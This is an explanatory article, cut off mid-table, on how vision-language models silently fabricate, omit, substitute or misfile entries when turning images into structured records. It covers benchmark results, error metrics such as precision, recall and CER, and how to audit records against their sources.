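# Detecting Fabricated and Dropped Entries in Records Made by Vision-Language Models

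## What a silent error in a record is

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and writes text. Organisations use VLMs to turn images into structured data, such as a photograph of a shelf into an inventory, or a page of an old register into a table of names and dates. The page, object or scene is the *source*, and the table, form or log that the model writes from it is the *record*. An *entry* is one item in the record, such as the row for one product, and a *field* is one value in an entry, such as a quantity. Other software often uses the record without going back to the image.

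A *silent error* is a mistake that leaves a record well formed and plausible, so nothing in the record signals a fault. Other mistakes are easier to spot. A date of 31 February fails a simple check, and a file that breaks off halfway will not load. But if a shelf holds 40 boxes of gloves and the record has 46, both numbers look plausible, and only a second look at the shelf will expose the error. The problem is older than AI. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and controlling medical record abstraction (MRA) error rates*, point out that when people copy data out of patient files, range checks miss any wrong value that is still plausible, and only a comparison with the file catches it.

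### From an image to a record

*Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (Lee, Ak and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a typical VLM. A vision encoder turns the image into numerical features. A connector translates those features into the form in which a language model represents words. The language model then writes the output one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on both the image and the text so far. Every word is therefore influenced by what is on the page and by what usually comes next in that sort of text. Researchers call the second influence the language prior.

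To get a record instead of running text, a developer also supplies a schema, a formal description of the output's required fields and their types. The output is usually JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A schema for a stock list might require an item name as text and a quantity as a whole number. A valid entry would be `{"item": "gloves", "quantity": 40}`.

Developers can enforce the schema while the model is writing. The programmer Simon Willison, in *OpenAI: Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), describes tools that do this by limiting the model's choice of each token to those that fit the schema. Under the stock-list schema, the model can write a number after `"quantity":` but not "illegible".

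### Why the errors look right

Optical character recognition (OCR) is the older technology for turning images of text into characters. When it fails on bad print, the output is often visibly garbled. Cuper and den Boer (2025), in *Digging Through Garbage*, collected examples from seventeenth-century Dutch newspapers, including "«ugcncii.Vaa" and "W-,ntw!lß". They count a word as garbage if nobody could work out the right word from the OCR output alone. Their best classifier caught 88% of the garbage in a test set, and 95% of the words it flagged were garbage. They add that a word can pass the filter and still be wrong. Older OCR also made silent errors, such as a misread digit in a column of figures, which doesn't look like garbage.

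With a VLM, more of the errors read well. Lee and colleagues produced 1,455 single-page documents in English, Chinese and Korean, altered about 5% of the characters, and had 15 systems transcribe the results. In one of the English tests, they shuffled the inner letters of words, so that "standard" became "sdanartd", and printed the scrambled words legibly. The two older OCR systems never restored the original word. The document-reading VLM olmOCR-2-7B restored 58.63% of the scrambled words, and the general-purpose Qwen3.5-4B restored 27.35%. But Gemini-2.5-Flash restored only 1.65%, and Gemini-3-Flash restored none. Rewriting is therefore common among VLMs but not inevitable, and a result for one model is poor evidence about another.

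Systems with similar overall accuracy can also differ in how often their errors are silent. In *Reading or Guessing?*, Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) ran five open-weight VLMs and two older recognisers on scans of Ancient Greek and Arabic books. On the Greek pages, the best older system and the best VLM both got a median of 4.1% of characters wrong. But when the VLMs got a word wrong, they put a real word in its place more often than the older systems did. The VLMs also had some loud failures that the older systems never produced, such as endless repetition and stray Latin letters in Arabic lines.

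Guessing without using the page does not explain these errors equally well for every model. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing each token's probability with and without the image. In Greek, whole-word substitutions depended less on the image than ordinary letter confusions did for olmOCR-2-7B, but more for Qwen3-VL-8B.

In *When Low CER is Not Enough*, Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026) tested 17 openly available systems on 175 pages from an archive of Uruguay's military dictatorship that human-rights investigators use. The VLM Qwen 3.6, in its reasoning mode, had a median character error rate of 1.72%, against 5.74% for docTR, the best of the older systems. Yet VLMs added names to lists even where the text was clear, and they replaced people and countries with different ones. The instructions for models that accept free-form prompts included "Do not invent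 missing text" and a marker for unreadable passages. Most of the VLMs compared on one unreadable patch still filled it with plausible words. These differed from model to model, which suggests that the words came from the language prior.

In that study, the VLM, Qwen 3.6, had a lower median error than docTR but a higher mean error (11.17% versus 10.23%), because it occasionally got a whole page badly wrong.

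### Four types of error

Suppose a delivery note has three lines: gloves 40, masks 12, syringes 75. A record of it can go wrong in four ways.

| Type | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | An entry or value with no basis in the source | The record has a fourth line, gowns 20 |
| Omission | An entry or value in the source that is absent from the record | The record has no line for masks |
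| Substitution | A value that exists in the source but appears in the record as something else | Syringes 75 becomes syringes 57 |
| Misfiling | A correctly read value in the wrong row, column or entry | Gloves 12, masks 40 |

Misfiling differs from the other errors because every value in the record is genuine. The quantities still add up to 127, and searching the delivery note for "12" or "40" finds a match.

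These definitions rest on what a person can establish by comparing the record with its source. Much of the literature instead uses the word "hallucination", which involves a judgment about the cause of the error. For instance, Gardella and colleagues treat misreading an "e" as a "c" on a damaged page as an ordinary recognition error, but treat a word that fits the context and has no visual support as a hallucination. Under the table's definitions, such a word is a substitution if it replaces something on the page and a fabrication if it does not.

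Some errors can be classified in two ways. If a list has the name Pérez and the record has Gómez in its place, an auditor who pairs the two entries counts one substitution, while an auditor who only looks up each name in the other document counts an omission and a fabrication. Error counts from two audits are comparable only if both used the same rule for pairing.

### Present, null and absent

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three states of a field when scoring extracted data: present with a value, explicitly null, or absent from the output. JSON Schema's reference page *null* notes that the last two are not equivalent in JSON. For an expiry date, the record might contain `"expiry": "2027-03"`, `"expiry": null`, or no `expiry` field.

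Whether a date, a null or a missing field in the record is an error depends on the source label. If the label has a date, a null or a missing field is an omission. If the label has no date, a null is correct and a date in the record is a fabrication. A null is hard to interpret on its own because a blank label, an illegible label and a label the model skipped can all produce one.

The schema influences which of these errors can occur. OpenAI's guide *Structured outputs* tells developers to mark every field as required, so the model returns a value for each and no field can be absent. A developer who expects blanks has to allow null as an alternative type. Otherwise, a text field can still hold an empty string, but a number field has to hold a number, whatever the label looks like. The guide warns that forcing the model to follow a schema can produce hallucinations when the input has nothing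 to do with the schema.

A record's validity is therefore no evidence that the record is true. The program that validates a record compares it with the schema, not with the source. It can confirm that a quantity is a whole number, but not whether the correct number is 57 or 75. It also cannot detect a dropped row, because a list of two entries is as valid as a list of three, unless the developer knew the right number beforehand and wrote it into the schema. All four faulty versions of the delivery note would pass. Google's *Structured outputs* guide tells developers to prepare for output that is "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect".

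### Error rates and what they divide by

The usual measure for transcribed text is the character error rate (CER). Software lines up the output with a correct reference text and finds the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one into the other:

CER = (insertions + deletions + replacements) / characters in the reference

In *Stringalign*, Moe and Roald (2026) calculate the CER for turning "string" into "align". This takes five edits, and "string" has six letters, so the CER is 5/6, or 83%. They note that the CER depends on conventions. Unicode, the standard numbering of characters, can store "Å" as one code or two, so a tool that counts codes can get a different rate from one that counts letters.

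The denominator matters more, especially for fabrication. If an output copies a 10-character reference perfectly and then adds 20 invented characters, dividing the 20 insertions by the reference length gives a CER of 200%. *Evaluating Cloud and Self-Hosted OCR Systems for Arabic, English, and French Documents* (2026) uses that definition, and also reports an average CER that caps each page at 100%. *GutenOCR* (2026) also calls its metric CER but divides by the longer of the two texts, which would give 67% for the same page.

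CER also weights every character equally. On a page of 2,000 characters, writing 57 for 75 counts as two edits and raises CER by 0.1 percentage points, the same as two wrong commas.

For records, the *field error rate*, which is the number of wrong fields divided by the number of fields checked, is closer to what a user cares about. This rate also depends on the choice of denominator. Garza and colleagues found 573 errors in an audit of data that hospital staff had copied from patient files. The forms had 48,880 fields, of which 18,843 were filled in, so the error rate was about 1.2% of all fields or 3.04% of the filled-in ones. (The paper prints the first figure as 1.24%, but its counts give 1.17%.) Both rates are valid, but counting blanks as correct makes a form with many blanks look accurate.

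A denominator can also leave out whole types of error. *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data* (2012), an audit of clinic databases in an HIV research network, gave missing values and values without a source their own codes. It counted both in its overall error rate but left them out when it compared major errors between variables, so omissions would not have made a variable look worse in that comparison.

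Two further measures distinguish fabrication from omission. *Precision* is the share of the record's entries that are correct, so fabricated entries lower it. *Recall* is the share of the source's items that the record correctly contains, so dropped entries lower it.

### A worked example: the stockroom

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stockroom holds 1,000 items and each should have one entry. A VLM writes a record of 970 entries from photographs of the shelves. Of these, 950 match real items and 20 are fabricated, matching nothing on the shelves. The other 50 items have no entry.

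| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 950 / 970 | 97.9% |
| Recall | 950 / 1,000 | 95.0% |
| Fabricated share of entries | 20 / 970 | 2.1% |
| Dropped share of items | 50 / 1,000 | 5.0% |
| All errors per item in the stockroom | 70 / 1,000 | 7.0% |
| Difference between the totals | 30 / 1,000 | 3.0% |

Suppose a record of 1,000 items omits 50 of them and includes 20 fabricated entries. It contains 70 errors, but its total is only 30 short, so a manager who knows the correct total may conclude that the record is 97% right. The total hides some of the errors because each fabricated entry cancels one dropped item in the count. With 50 of each, the totals would agree and the record would contain 100 errors.

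A clerk who prints the record and looks for every entry on the shelves is doing a *record-to-source check*. This check will find all 20 fabrications, because those items are not on the shelves, but none of the 50 omissions, because they are not on the printout. Finding the omissions takes a *source-to-record check*, which starts from the items on the shelves and looks for each one in the record. This check misses the 20 fabrications, so an auditor who wants both numbers has to sample in both directions.

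### Three tasks for an audit

The goal of an audit may be to flag faulty entries, estimate the error rate, or correct the record, and a method that suits one goal may be useless for another.

Flagging means pointing at particular entries that deserve a second look. This works for a fabricated entry, but a dropped item has no entry to point at, so a flag can only mark a shelf or a page as incomplete. Estimating the rate needs a random sample and does not require finding every fault. If a clerk checks 100 random entries from the stockroom record and cannot find two of the items, about 2% of the entries are probably fabricated, even though the clerk has not found the other 18. Correcting takes the most work, because somebody has to go back to the source and get the right value.

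The hospital audit combined the three. A second person recopied a sample of cases, and a script listed every difference between the two versions. Staff then checked the patient files to see which value was correct, calculated the error rate, and gave each hospital a plan for dealing with the errors.

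## Tests on documents with a known answer

A benchmark for document reading has a fixed set of documents, an answer key with the correct values, and a program that scores each system's output against the key. Because the key lists everything the record should contain, the program can find dropped entries as easily as invented ones.

People make some answer keys by reading the documents and writing down the answers. This is slow, and the readers make mistakes. Other keys come from a program that fills in blank documents with made-up data, so every value is known in advance. *VAREX* (2026) uses this method to test 20 models on government forms. The key is exact, but the documents may be tidier than those a real office receives.

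### Pairing two lists

Ferguson and colleagues at Contextual AI published ExtractBench in February 2026. It uses 35 PDFs of five kinds: company financial filings, credit agreements, research papers, résumés and sports results. Three annotators wrote an answer key of 12,867 values, and the seven financial filings took 56 of their 68 hours. Each field has its own scoring rule. An identifier has to match exactly, an amount may differ by a rounding error, and "ABC Corp" counts as "ABC Corporation".

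Lists need an extra step. If a paper has 100 references and the model leaves out the second, a program that compares the lists by position will mark all the later references wrong, although the model made only one mistake. ExtractBench gives both lists to another model, which sorts the items into matched pairs, items only in the key (omissions), and items only in the output (fabrications or duplicates). A program then compares the fields within each matched pair, which reveals substitutions and many misfilings.

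The pairing model can make mistakes too. Other benchmarks avoid this with a fixed algorithm that picks the pairing with the fewest mismatched fields. Ferguson and colleagues also report their main results as pass rates, which don't show how many entries the models dropped and how many they invented.

### Valid records with wrong contents

Ferguson and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 35 documents. Of the 210 attempts, 107 (51%) produced valid JSON that fitted the schema.

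| Documents | Average pages | Fields in schema | Tokens in the correct output | Valid outputs | Fields passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 137 | 13 | 900 | 67% | 56.3% |
| Research papers | 42 | 16 | 25,000 | 39% | 20.8% |
| Résumés | 3 | 31 | 3,000 | 62% | 18.4% |
| Sports results | 3 | 12 | 3,000 | 90% | 12.5% |
| Financial filings | 60 | 369 | 24,000 | 0% | 0% |

The 0% for financial filings is the best-known result, but it provides little information about silent errors. Of the 103 invalid attempts across all the documents, 41 returned nothing usable, 31 had a stray comma that broke the JSON, and 20 failed because the PDF was over Anthropic's 100-page limit. The other 11 exceeded a limit on input or output length. Any program that tried to load these records would have reported an error.

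In the valid outputs, 72.9% of fields passed. The other 27.1% were silent errors, because the records containing them loaded without an error message. The 72.9% pass rate probably overstates the models' accuracy, because they produced valid output mostly on the easier documents.

The sports results had the highest share of valid outputs and, apart from the filings, the lowest pass rate. The pass rate counts 12 fields per document, while the key has about 104 values per document, because a whole list of athletes can count as one field. Ferguson and colleagues point out that a list can fail because of its structure even when most of its values are right. The 87.5% failure rate therefore doesn't mean that 87.5% of the names and times were wrong.

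Models also return valid but incorrect output on much simpler documents. In *Beyond Accuracy* (September 2026), a study from the insurer John Hancock, Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues generated images of bank checks and asked five commercial systems for the payee, amount, date and bank. On 750 test checks, all five systems returned valid JSON every time, but the share of checks with all four fields correct ranged from 14.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 45.4% for GPT-4.1, both 2025 models.

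Most of the errors were in dates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 304 correct dates and 686 false ones. Patel and colleagues explain that the model extracted every string on the check that looked like a date. A date that appears on the check but isn't the date of the check is a misfiling.

The study reports a recall of 0.99 for these dates, but the model gave only 304 correct dates on 750 checks, so it was right on at most 41% of them. Recall could be that high only if wrong dates didn't count as missed.

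GPT-4.1 made the same kind of error less often, with 337 false dates. Five changes to its instructions, including an explicit date format and worked examples, raised its date accuracy only from about 79% to 81%. It did no better with a separate OCR step, producing 360 false dates. *OCR or Not?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of older models on business documents, also found no general benefit from OCR. The models made the fewest errors overall when given only the image, though they misread the text itself more often.

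Extra training on 2,998 similar checks helped much more: the small open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B then got all four fields right on 88.9% of the test checks. Patel and colleagues also tried the 3B version, trained on the same data, on 400 checks from a public dataset with a different design. It gave the date as 06/05/2024 for all 400. Every training check had a date in 2024, and the model had apparently learned to produce a typical date instead of reading one. Each of those dates would pass a format test, and a reviewer who saw only a few of the records might not notice anything odd.

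Error rates also differ sharply between fields on the same page. On 1,000 generated insurance forms, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy was 77%, but it was right on 93% of ordinary text fields and only 48% of checkbox and yes/no fields.

### Long lists and dropped entries

In ExtractBench, the longest documents were the easiest. Credit agreements averaged 137 pages, yet the four models that could accept files of that length passed 81% to 87% of the fields. The models had to extract 13 fields from each agreement, which takes about 900 tokens of output. A research paper is a third as long, but its reference list can have hundreds of items, and copying them all takes about 25,000 tokens.

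Output length matters because a model writes one token at a time, and each additional entry is another chance to break the format, skip an item or stop early. Each model also has a limit on how much it can write. As a made-up example, suppose each entry has a 0.1% chance of breaking the file. A list of 10 entries would then fail 1% of the time, and a list of 300 would fail 26% of the time. Longer input doesn't add this risk, though the model still has to find the right passage.

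ExtractBench has only five kinds of document, so it can't fully separate the effect of output length from that of the number of fields in the schema. The financial filings had both a long output and by far the largest schema, and Ferguson and colleagues name each factor, at different points, as the main predictor of failure. The research papers are better evidence for the effect of output length, because they had only three more fields than the credit agreements.

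Ferguson and colleagues also repeated the test with the providers' structured-output modes, which force the output to fit the schema. The share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, mainly because the providers rejected some schemas as too complex. But where a provider accepted the schema, the results could improve a lot. For example, the share of fields in research papers that GPT-5.2 passed rose from 6% to 51%.

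These models are about a year old, and newer systems have been tested on similar tasks. The software company LlamaIndex has its own benchmark, also called ExtractBench but unrelated to Contextual AI's. Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) describe the LlamaIndex benchmark, which has 370 documents, in a July report. They ran 14 systems on it in June and July. LlamaIndex sells extraction software, and its own product ranked first.

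The results for other companies' models are still useful. Gemini 3.5 Flash had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages and 27.9% on documents of more than 50. All six VLMs scored below 10% on tables with more than a thousand rows. Most of the loss on long documents was in recall, because the systems dropped whole entries instead of misreading them. This doesn't contradict the result for credit agreements, because many of these long documents contain long lists.

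A list that stops at row 60 of 1,000 can still be valid JSON, so the loss of the other 940 rows is a silent error. Coding agents, which can open a file repeatedly, write programs to process it and check their own output, did much better. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 88.1% on the long documents. Early stopping therefore seems to come largely from asking for the whole record in a single pass.

Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues describe the opposite failure, inventing values for blank fields, as typical of dense forms. A single score for all documents would hide which kinds of source tend to produce omissions and which fabrications.

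For many of the real documents, a value entered the answer key when several extraction systems agreed on it, and a reviewer settled the disagreements. If all the systems dropped the same row or misread the same digit, the key would contain the error. This is less likely for the scanned forms, because a person checked every field, and the long generated lists have exact keys.

### Rewriting legible text

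Lee and colleagues, at Amazon, also report how seven systems transcribed 1,706 English documents with altered words. The researchers shuffled the inner letters, swapped letters for similar-looking ones ("standard" became "stsnbard"), or replaced every letter at random. They instructed the models not to add any text that wasn't in the document.

In a test on research papers, about 12% of the words were altered with look-alike letters. The word-level F1 of the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-235B fell by 12.4 percentage points, which is roughly what would happen if it got nearly all the altered words wrong. Tesseract, an older OCR program, lost 0.2 points, and four VLMs built for reading documents lost between 1.6 and 8.5 points.

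Qwen3-VL-235B lost only 1.9 points when the letters were random, so it could usually copy a meaningless string, and difficulty recognising letters doesn't explain the result. It failed when the string resembled a real word, and in 80% of those failures it wrote the original word. GLM-OCR, one of the specialised models, failed far less often, but it also wrote the original word in 66% of its failures. Training a model to read documents seems to make this rewriting less frequent without eliminating it.

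The character-level score of Qwen3-VL-235B fell by only 3.1 points in the same test, because a "corrected" word shares most of its letters with the one on the page. Such corrections could be serious in a stock list or a register of names, where an unusual product code or surname may also be one letter away from a more familiar one. Lee and colleagues don't give separate results for names or codes.

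Gardella and colleagues found similar behaviour on real pages in their July 2026 test on the Uruguayan archive. Qwen 3.6 corrected the misspelling "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged, so a reader can't assume that the model always preserves misspellings or always corrects them. Surya-OCR, a specialised VLM, made fewer corrections but sometimes turned unclear Spanish text into English words.

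The swapped names of people and countries are more worrying than the spelling changes. The swaps mostly occurred where the text was legible, and the new name was usually of the same kind as the old one, such as one country for another. The sentence still reads well, and the CER hardly changes. The models also sometimes skipped large blocks at the start, middle or end of a page, and long rows of dots often triggered endless repetition. These larger failures do raise the CER, so it is reasonably good at exposing a lost paragraph but very poor at exposing a changed name. Gardella and colleagues gave examples of these failures but not a rate for each type.

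### Failures that cluster on a few pages

In the Uruguayan test, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had a median CER of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%. Half of the pages had a CER of 1.72% or less, so the worse half must have averaged more than 20% to produce that mean.

The errors were probably more concentrated than that. If 17 of the 175 pages were completely wrong and the rest had an error rate of 1.72%, the mean would be about 11%. Runaway repetition can push a single page's error rate above 100%, so even fewer pages could account for that mean, but we can't work out the exact number from the two averages.

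The few bad pages change the comparison with older OCR. Of the 14 VLM set-ups, 12 beat docTR on median CER, but only five did on mean CER. On the mean share of wrong words, 12 beat docTR. On this evidence, an archive that wants most pages to be readable would choose a VLM, but one that needs every page to be readable would also need a way to find the bad ones. A quick look at the output is unlikely to be enough. If one page in ten fails, a person who checks five random pages has a 59% chance of seeing no failure.

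Errors cluster in structured records too. For *ExtractBench Pro*, a November follow-up from LlamaIndex, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) generated 100 difficult documents with 144,141 values in the answer key. To find many of these values, a system must apply a rule from elsewhere in the document, trace a diagram or add up figures. Claude Code with Opus 5.5 got 61 documents completely right, two more than Codex with GPT-6 Astra, but its average F1 score was lower, at 93.1% compared with 96.3%.

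The 22 documents with special interpretation rules show the clustering most clearly. LlamaIndex's most thorough product setting had an average F1 of 99.7% on them, and 36% of the documents were perfect. These documents have about 5,500 values each. If the errors were spread evenly, each document would have around 17 of them and none would be perfect. (The documents vary in size, so this is only a rough calculation.)

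One reason for clustering is that a single misunderstanding can make many values wrong. In one generated document, a report of share holdings, a note on page 2 states that a later table replaces the earlier ones. A system that misses the note and uses the original table gets 308 of the 3,986 values wrong. Each wrong value appears in the document, and all of them come from one mistake, so counting them as independent errors would misrepresent how the system fails.

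The three best systems failed on different documents, and at least one of them produced a perfect record for 84 of the 100. This suggests that combining systems could help. However, the researchers used an answer key to identify the correct record, while a user with three conflicting records would still have to find out which one to believe.

### Types of failure on difficult documents

*CC-OCR v2* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 7,093 samples, including photographs of crumpled paper, screens, receipts and handwriting. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest on field extraction, at 69.4%, but it scored 94.0% on plain transcription. This gap suggests that reading the characters is often the easier part of making a record, though the comparison is rough because the two tasks use different samples and scoring rules.

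Peng and colleagues give examples of 13 types of failure. Six of them bear directly on records:

| Name in CC-OCR v2 | What happens | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Schema-axis inversion | The model reads a value correctly and puts it in the wrong field | Misfiling |
| Shape-similar substitution | A character becomes another that looks like it | Substitution |
| Seal hallucination | The model writes plausible but wrong text for an unclear seal | Substitution or fabrication |
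| Low-resource-to-English drift | Unclear text in a less common language comes out as English | Substitution |
| Crumpled-paper error | Folds, blur or a slanted view lead to gaps and wrong words | Omission and substitution |
| Merged-cell structure error | The model reads the cells but loses the structure of the table | Often misfiling |

The right remedy depends on the cause of the error. A sharper photograph might prevent an error caused by crumpled paper, but it won't help when the model has read the number correctly and put it in the wrong cell.

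Scores varied widely by type of document. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.7% on reports but 42.5% on receipts. Qwen3.7-Plus had the best score on receipts, 72.4%, and Seed 2.0 Pro had the best on handwriting, 73.1%. Qwen3.7-Plus also came first overall, but it is an Alibaba model and many of the researchers work at Alibaba, so an independent run would be valuable.

### From a benchmark to a user's own documents

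A benchmark's overall score depends on its mix of documents. In the LlamaIndex test, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 79.8% overall. Reweighting its separate scores for short and long documents would give an average of about 82% for a user with nine short documents for every long one, and about 58% for a user with equal numbers of each. Reweighting helps, but it assumes that the user's long documents resemble the ones in the test.

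Failure rates on test documents often won't match those in ordinary use, because researchers choose documents that show differences between systems. Peng and colleagues removed samples that even small models could handle and added known failures from real use. Zhang and colleagues made their generated documents harder whenever the trial systems did too well. A failure rate of 39% on such documents doesn't predict the rate on ordinary invoices. Tests can also understate failures. Patel and colleagues warn that real checks and forms vary more than their generated ones and have worse scanning faults.

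Small changes in the images can also change the ranking. Reducto's *Introducing BenchBench* describes a test of eight document-reading products, including Reducto's own, on 12 public benchmarks. Tilting the pages by 2 to 4 degrees lowered the scores by a median of only 2.2%, but it changed the winner on six benchmarks. A lead of a point or two is therefore a weak reason to choose a system.

A single run can be misleading too. In the humanities benchmark from RISE at the University of Basel, two recent runs of Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the same week scored 92.04 and 25.39 on a table of twentieth-century minutes. A different setting or a technical fault might explain the gap. Either could also happen in an office, and someone who had seen only the higher score would have no reason to expect it.

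Benchmarks help users decide which errors to look for, such as missing rows in long tables, values entered for blank fields in half-empty forms, and lists containing names that differ from those on the page. To learn how often these errors occur in their own records, users need people who haven't seen the model's output to write an answer key for a random sample of the sources.

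## Tests on photographs of objects and shelves

To list the objects in a photograph of a shelf, the model has to decide what counts as one object, find every object and stop after the last one. No text in the image gives the right number of entries, whereas an invoice often has numbered lines and usually has a total at the bottom.

Most tests of this ability ask the model how many objects there are, because the answer key then needs only one number per photograph.

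### Counting in 2025 and 2026

*Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, October 2025) tested eight models on pictures of outlined triangles, circles and squares on a white background, with 1 to 20 of each shape and no overlaps. The best model, Qwen2.5 72B, gave the right number 60% of the time when there was one kind of shape and 45% of the time when there were three. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 58% to 30%. Most errors were small, and Qwen's counts were off by an average of 5%.

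A year later, the best models could count far more objects in similar pictures. Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tested nine models on pictures of black dots. Gemini 3.7 Flash counted correctly in all 50 pictures in the main comparison, which had up to 60 dots each, and its accuracy stayed at 80% or more up to about 150 dots. Accuracy stayed at that level up to about 20 dots for Claude Sonnet 5 and 7 for GPT-5 mini. The two studies used different pictures, so their results don't show exactly how much models improved.

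Photographs are much harder. On 100 photographs from the public dataset FSC-147, each with 8 to 80 objects, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the exact number of objects for 52 and Claude Sonnet 5 for 24. When there were more than 60 objects, even the strongest models were right only about 20% of the time.

Jia and colleagues also had the models put a numbered mark on each object and compared the marks with the objects' true positions. The comparison distinguishes a duplicate (a second mark on the same object) from a phantom (a mark on nothing) and an omission (an object with no mark). For every 100 objects in the dense photographs, Gemini 3.1 Pro left 28.7 unmarked and made only 1.8 duplicates. Omission was the main failure among the models that could point accurately. The figures for the other models are harder to interpret, because a mark that lands too far from its object counts as a phantom and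 also leaves the object unmarked.

Mirrors and glass add another difficulty because one object can appear several times in a photograph. *PhysCount* (Lu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 models on 546 such photographs. Each type of object had a group of questions, seven on average, such as how many cats are visible, how many cats there really are, and how many appear both directly and in a reflection. The best model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered every question correctly in 13.36% of the groups, while people did so in 95.98%.

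The all-or-nothing scoring makes the model look worse than it is. If errors were independent, a model that got 75% of the questions right would get all seven right only 13% of the time. But Gemini's count of the real objects was also off by 2.0 on average, compared with 0.02 for people. In an inventory, a reflection listed as a separate item would be a fabrication, and a second reading of the same photograph could easily repeat the error.

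### Two counts in one response

A wrong number doesn't always mean that the model failed to find the objects. Shi, Gan and Jiang (2026), in *From Seeing to Reporting*, an October study, describe four stages between an image and an answer:

1. The model writes a *response*, which is raw text.
2. A program decodes the text into entries, each with a class name and a location. (Shi, Gan and Jiang call these entries "records".)
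3. The program builds a *set* from the entries of one or more responses, for example by keeping only the entries that two responses share.
4. A rule takes the *answer* from the set or the response, such as the number of objects in each class.

A response can contain two counts. The *stated count* is the number the model writes. The *list count* is the number of entries a program counts in the model's list.

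Shi and colleagues had GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 list and count the shapes in 50 computer-drawn scenes, each with 121 to 200 small shapes of five kinds. They called a list exact if it had one entry for every shape, with the right class and a position within 20 pixels, and no other entries. GPT-6.1 wrote an exact list for 20 scenes, but its stated counts were wrong for 19 of them. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote 39 exact lists and misstated the counts for all 39. In one scene, GPT-6.1 listed all 173 shapes correctly and then stated counts that add up to 188.

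Sonnet's result depends on a small correction. The model often wrote "diamond" for a tilted square, although the prompt listed the allowed names, so a program changed "diamond" to "square" before scoring.

Across all 50 scenes, the length of GPT-6.1's list differed from the true total by an average of 0.04 shapes, while its stated total was off by 7.78. For Sonnet, the figures were 0.02 and 10.48.

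Despite these nearly perfect totals, only 20 of GPT-6.1's lists were exact. The errors in its list counts for each class added up to 1.6 per scene. Since the totals were nearly perfect, most of that must come from shapes listed under the wrong class, which makes one class too large and another too small.

The list count can also be much worse than the stated count. Gemini 3.8 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, wrote long lists in which most entries had no valid class and some coordinates repeated. When the prompt asked for the counts before the list, its list counts were off by 129 per scene and its stated counts by 46. Shi and colleagues therefore check each list for four warning signs:

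- More than 10% of the entries have no valid class.
- More than 10% of the coordinates are repeats.
- The list is less than half, or more than one and a half times, as long as the stated total.
- The response stopped because it reached the output limit.

In the tests where the models had to give the list first, this check flagged 45 of Gemini's 50 lists and none from the other two models. Gemini's default setting, which uses more reasoning, reduced the share of flagged lists from 90% to 12%.

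A gap between the two counts proves that at least one is wrong, but it doesn't show which. If the list has 9 entries and the model states 10, the gap is the same whether the true number is 9 or 10. The counts can also agree and both be wrong, which was common on real photographs.

### When the list is wrong too

The table gives the average error per image when the model was told to give the counts first. For the drawn scenes, the error for each image is the sum of the errors in the five classes. The photographs had one class each.

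| Images | Objects per image | GPT-6.1, stated | GPT-6.1, list | Sonnet 5.5, stated | Sonnet 5.5, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with few objects (PixMo-Count) | 6.0 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Dense photographs (FSC-147) | 43.8 | 2.73 | 2.70 | 9.24 | 8.85 |
| Drawn scenes | 164.3 | 10.84 | 2.64 | 35.02 | 5.42 |

Counting the listed objects with a program removed most of the error in the drawn scenes but almost none in the photographs. On the dense photographs, the program's count of Sonnet's list was off by nearly nine objects, about as much as the count Sonnet stated. The result was similar for aerial photographs with several classes of object, because counting a list accurately doesn't correct for objects missing from it. GPT-6.1 listed 88% of the objects in these photographs, and Sonnet listed 68%.

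Shi and colleagues also had the models draw a box around every object in 60 photographs from SKU-110K, a public dataset of densely packed retail shelves. An entry counted as correct only if its box overlapped the true box by at least 0.75, where overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. This test is strict, because a box of exactly the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a seventh of its width.

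Many of the "false" entries on these shelves may therefore be real products with badly placed boxes, so the results don't measure the fabrication rate. But they do show that the lists were unreliable for locating products. When GPT-6.1 read each photograph a second time, it failed to confirm an average of 34 entries from its first reading, and almost none of those had a correct box.

### When to delete an unconfirmed entry

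One repair is to delete every entry that a second reading doesn't confirm. Whether this helps depends on how many of the deleted entries were real.

Shi and colleagues define the *set error* as the number of entries that match no object plus the number of objects that match no entry. Deleting a false entry lowers the set error by one. Deleting a real entry raises it by one, because an object has lost its entry. If a program deletes D entries and R of them were real, then:

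change in set error = R − (D − R) = 2R − D

Deletion therefore reduces the set error only when R is less than half of D. For example, deleting ten entries, three of them real, removes seven errors and creates three, so the set error falls by four. R should count only the objects left without an entry, because deleting one of two entries for the same box of gloves still leaves the box recorded.

The threshold of one half applies when a false entry and a missing one are equally harmful. If a missing entry is three times as harmful, deletion helps only when fewer than a quarter of the deleted entries were real. In general, the threshold is the harm from a false entry divided by the sum of the harms from a false entry and a missing one.

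Here are four of the 54 combinations of models and image sets that the researchers tried, with averages per photograph:

| Photographs | First reading | Second reading | Entries deleted | Real objects lost | Change in set error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shelves | GPT-6.1 | GPT-6.1 | 33.9 | 0.5 | −32.9 |
| Shelves | GPT-6.1 | Sonnet 5.5 | 153.8 | 43.1 | −67.7 |
| FSC-147 | GPT-6.1 | GPT-6.1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | +0.8 |
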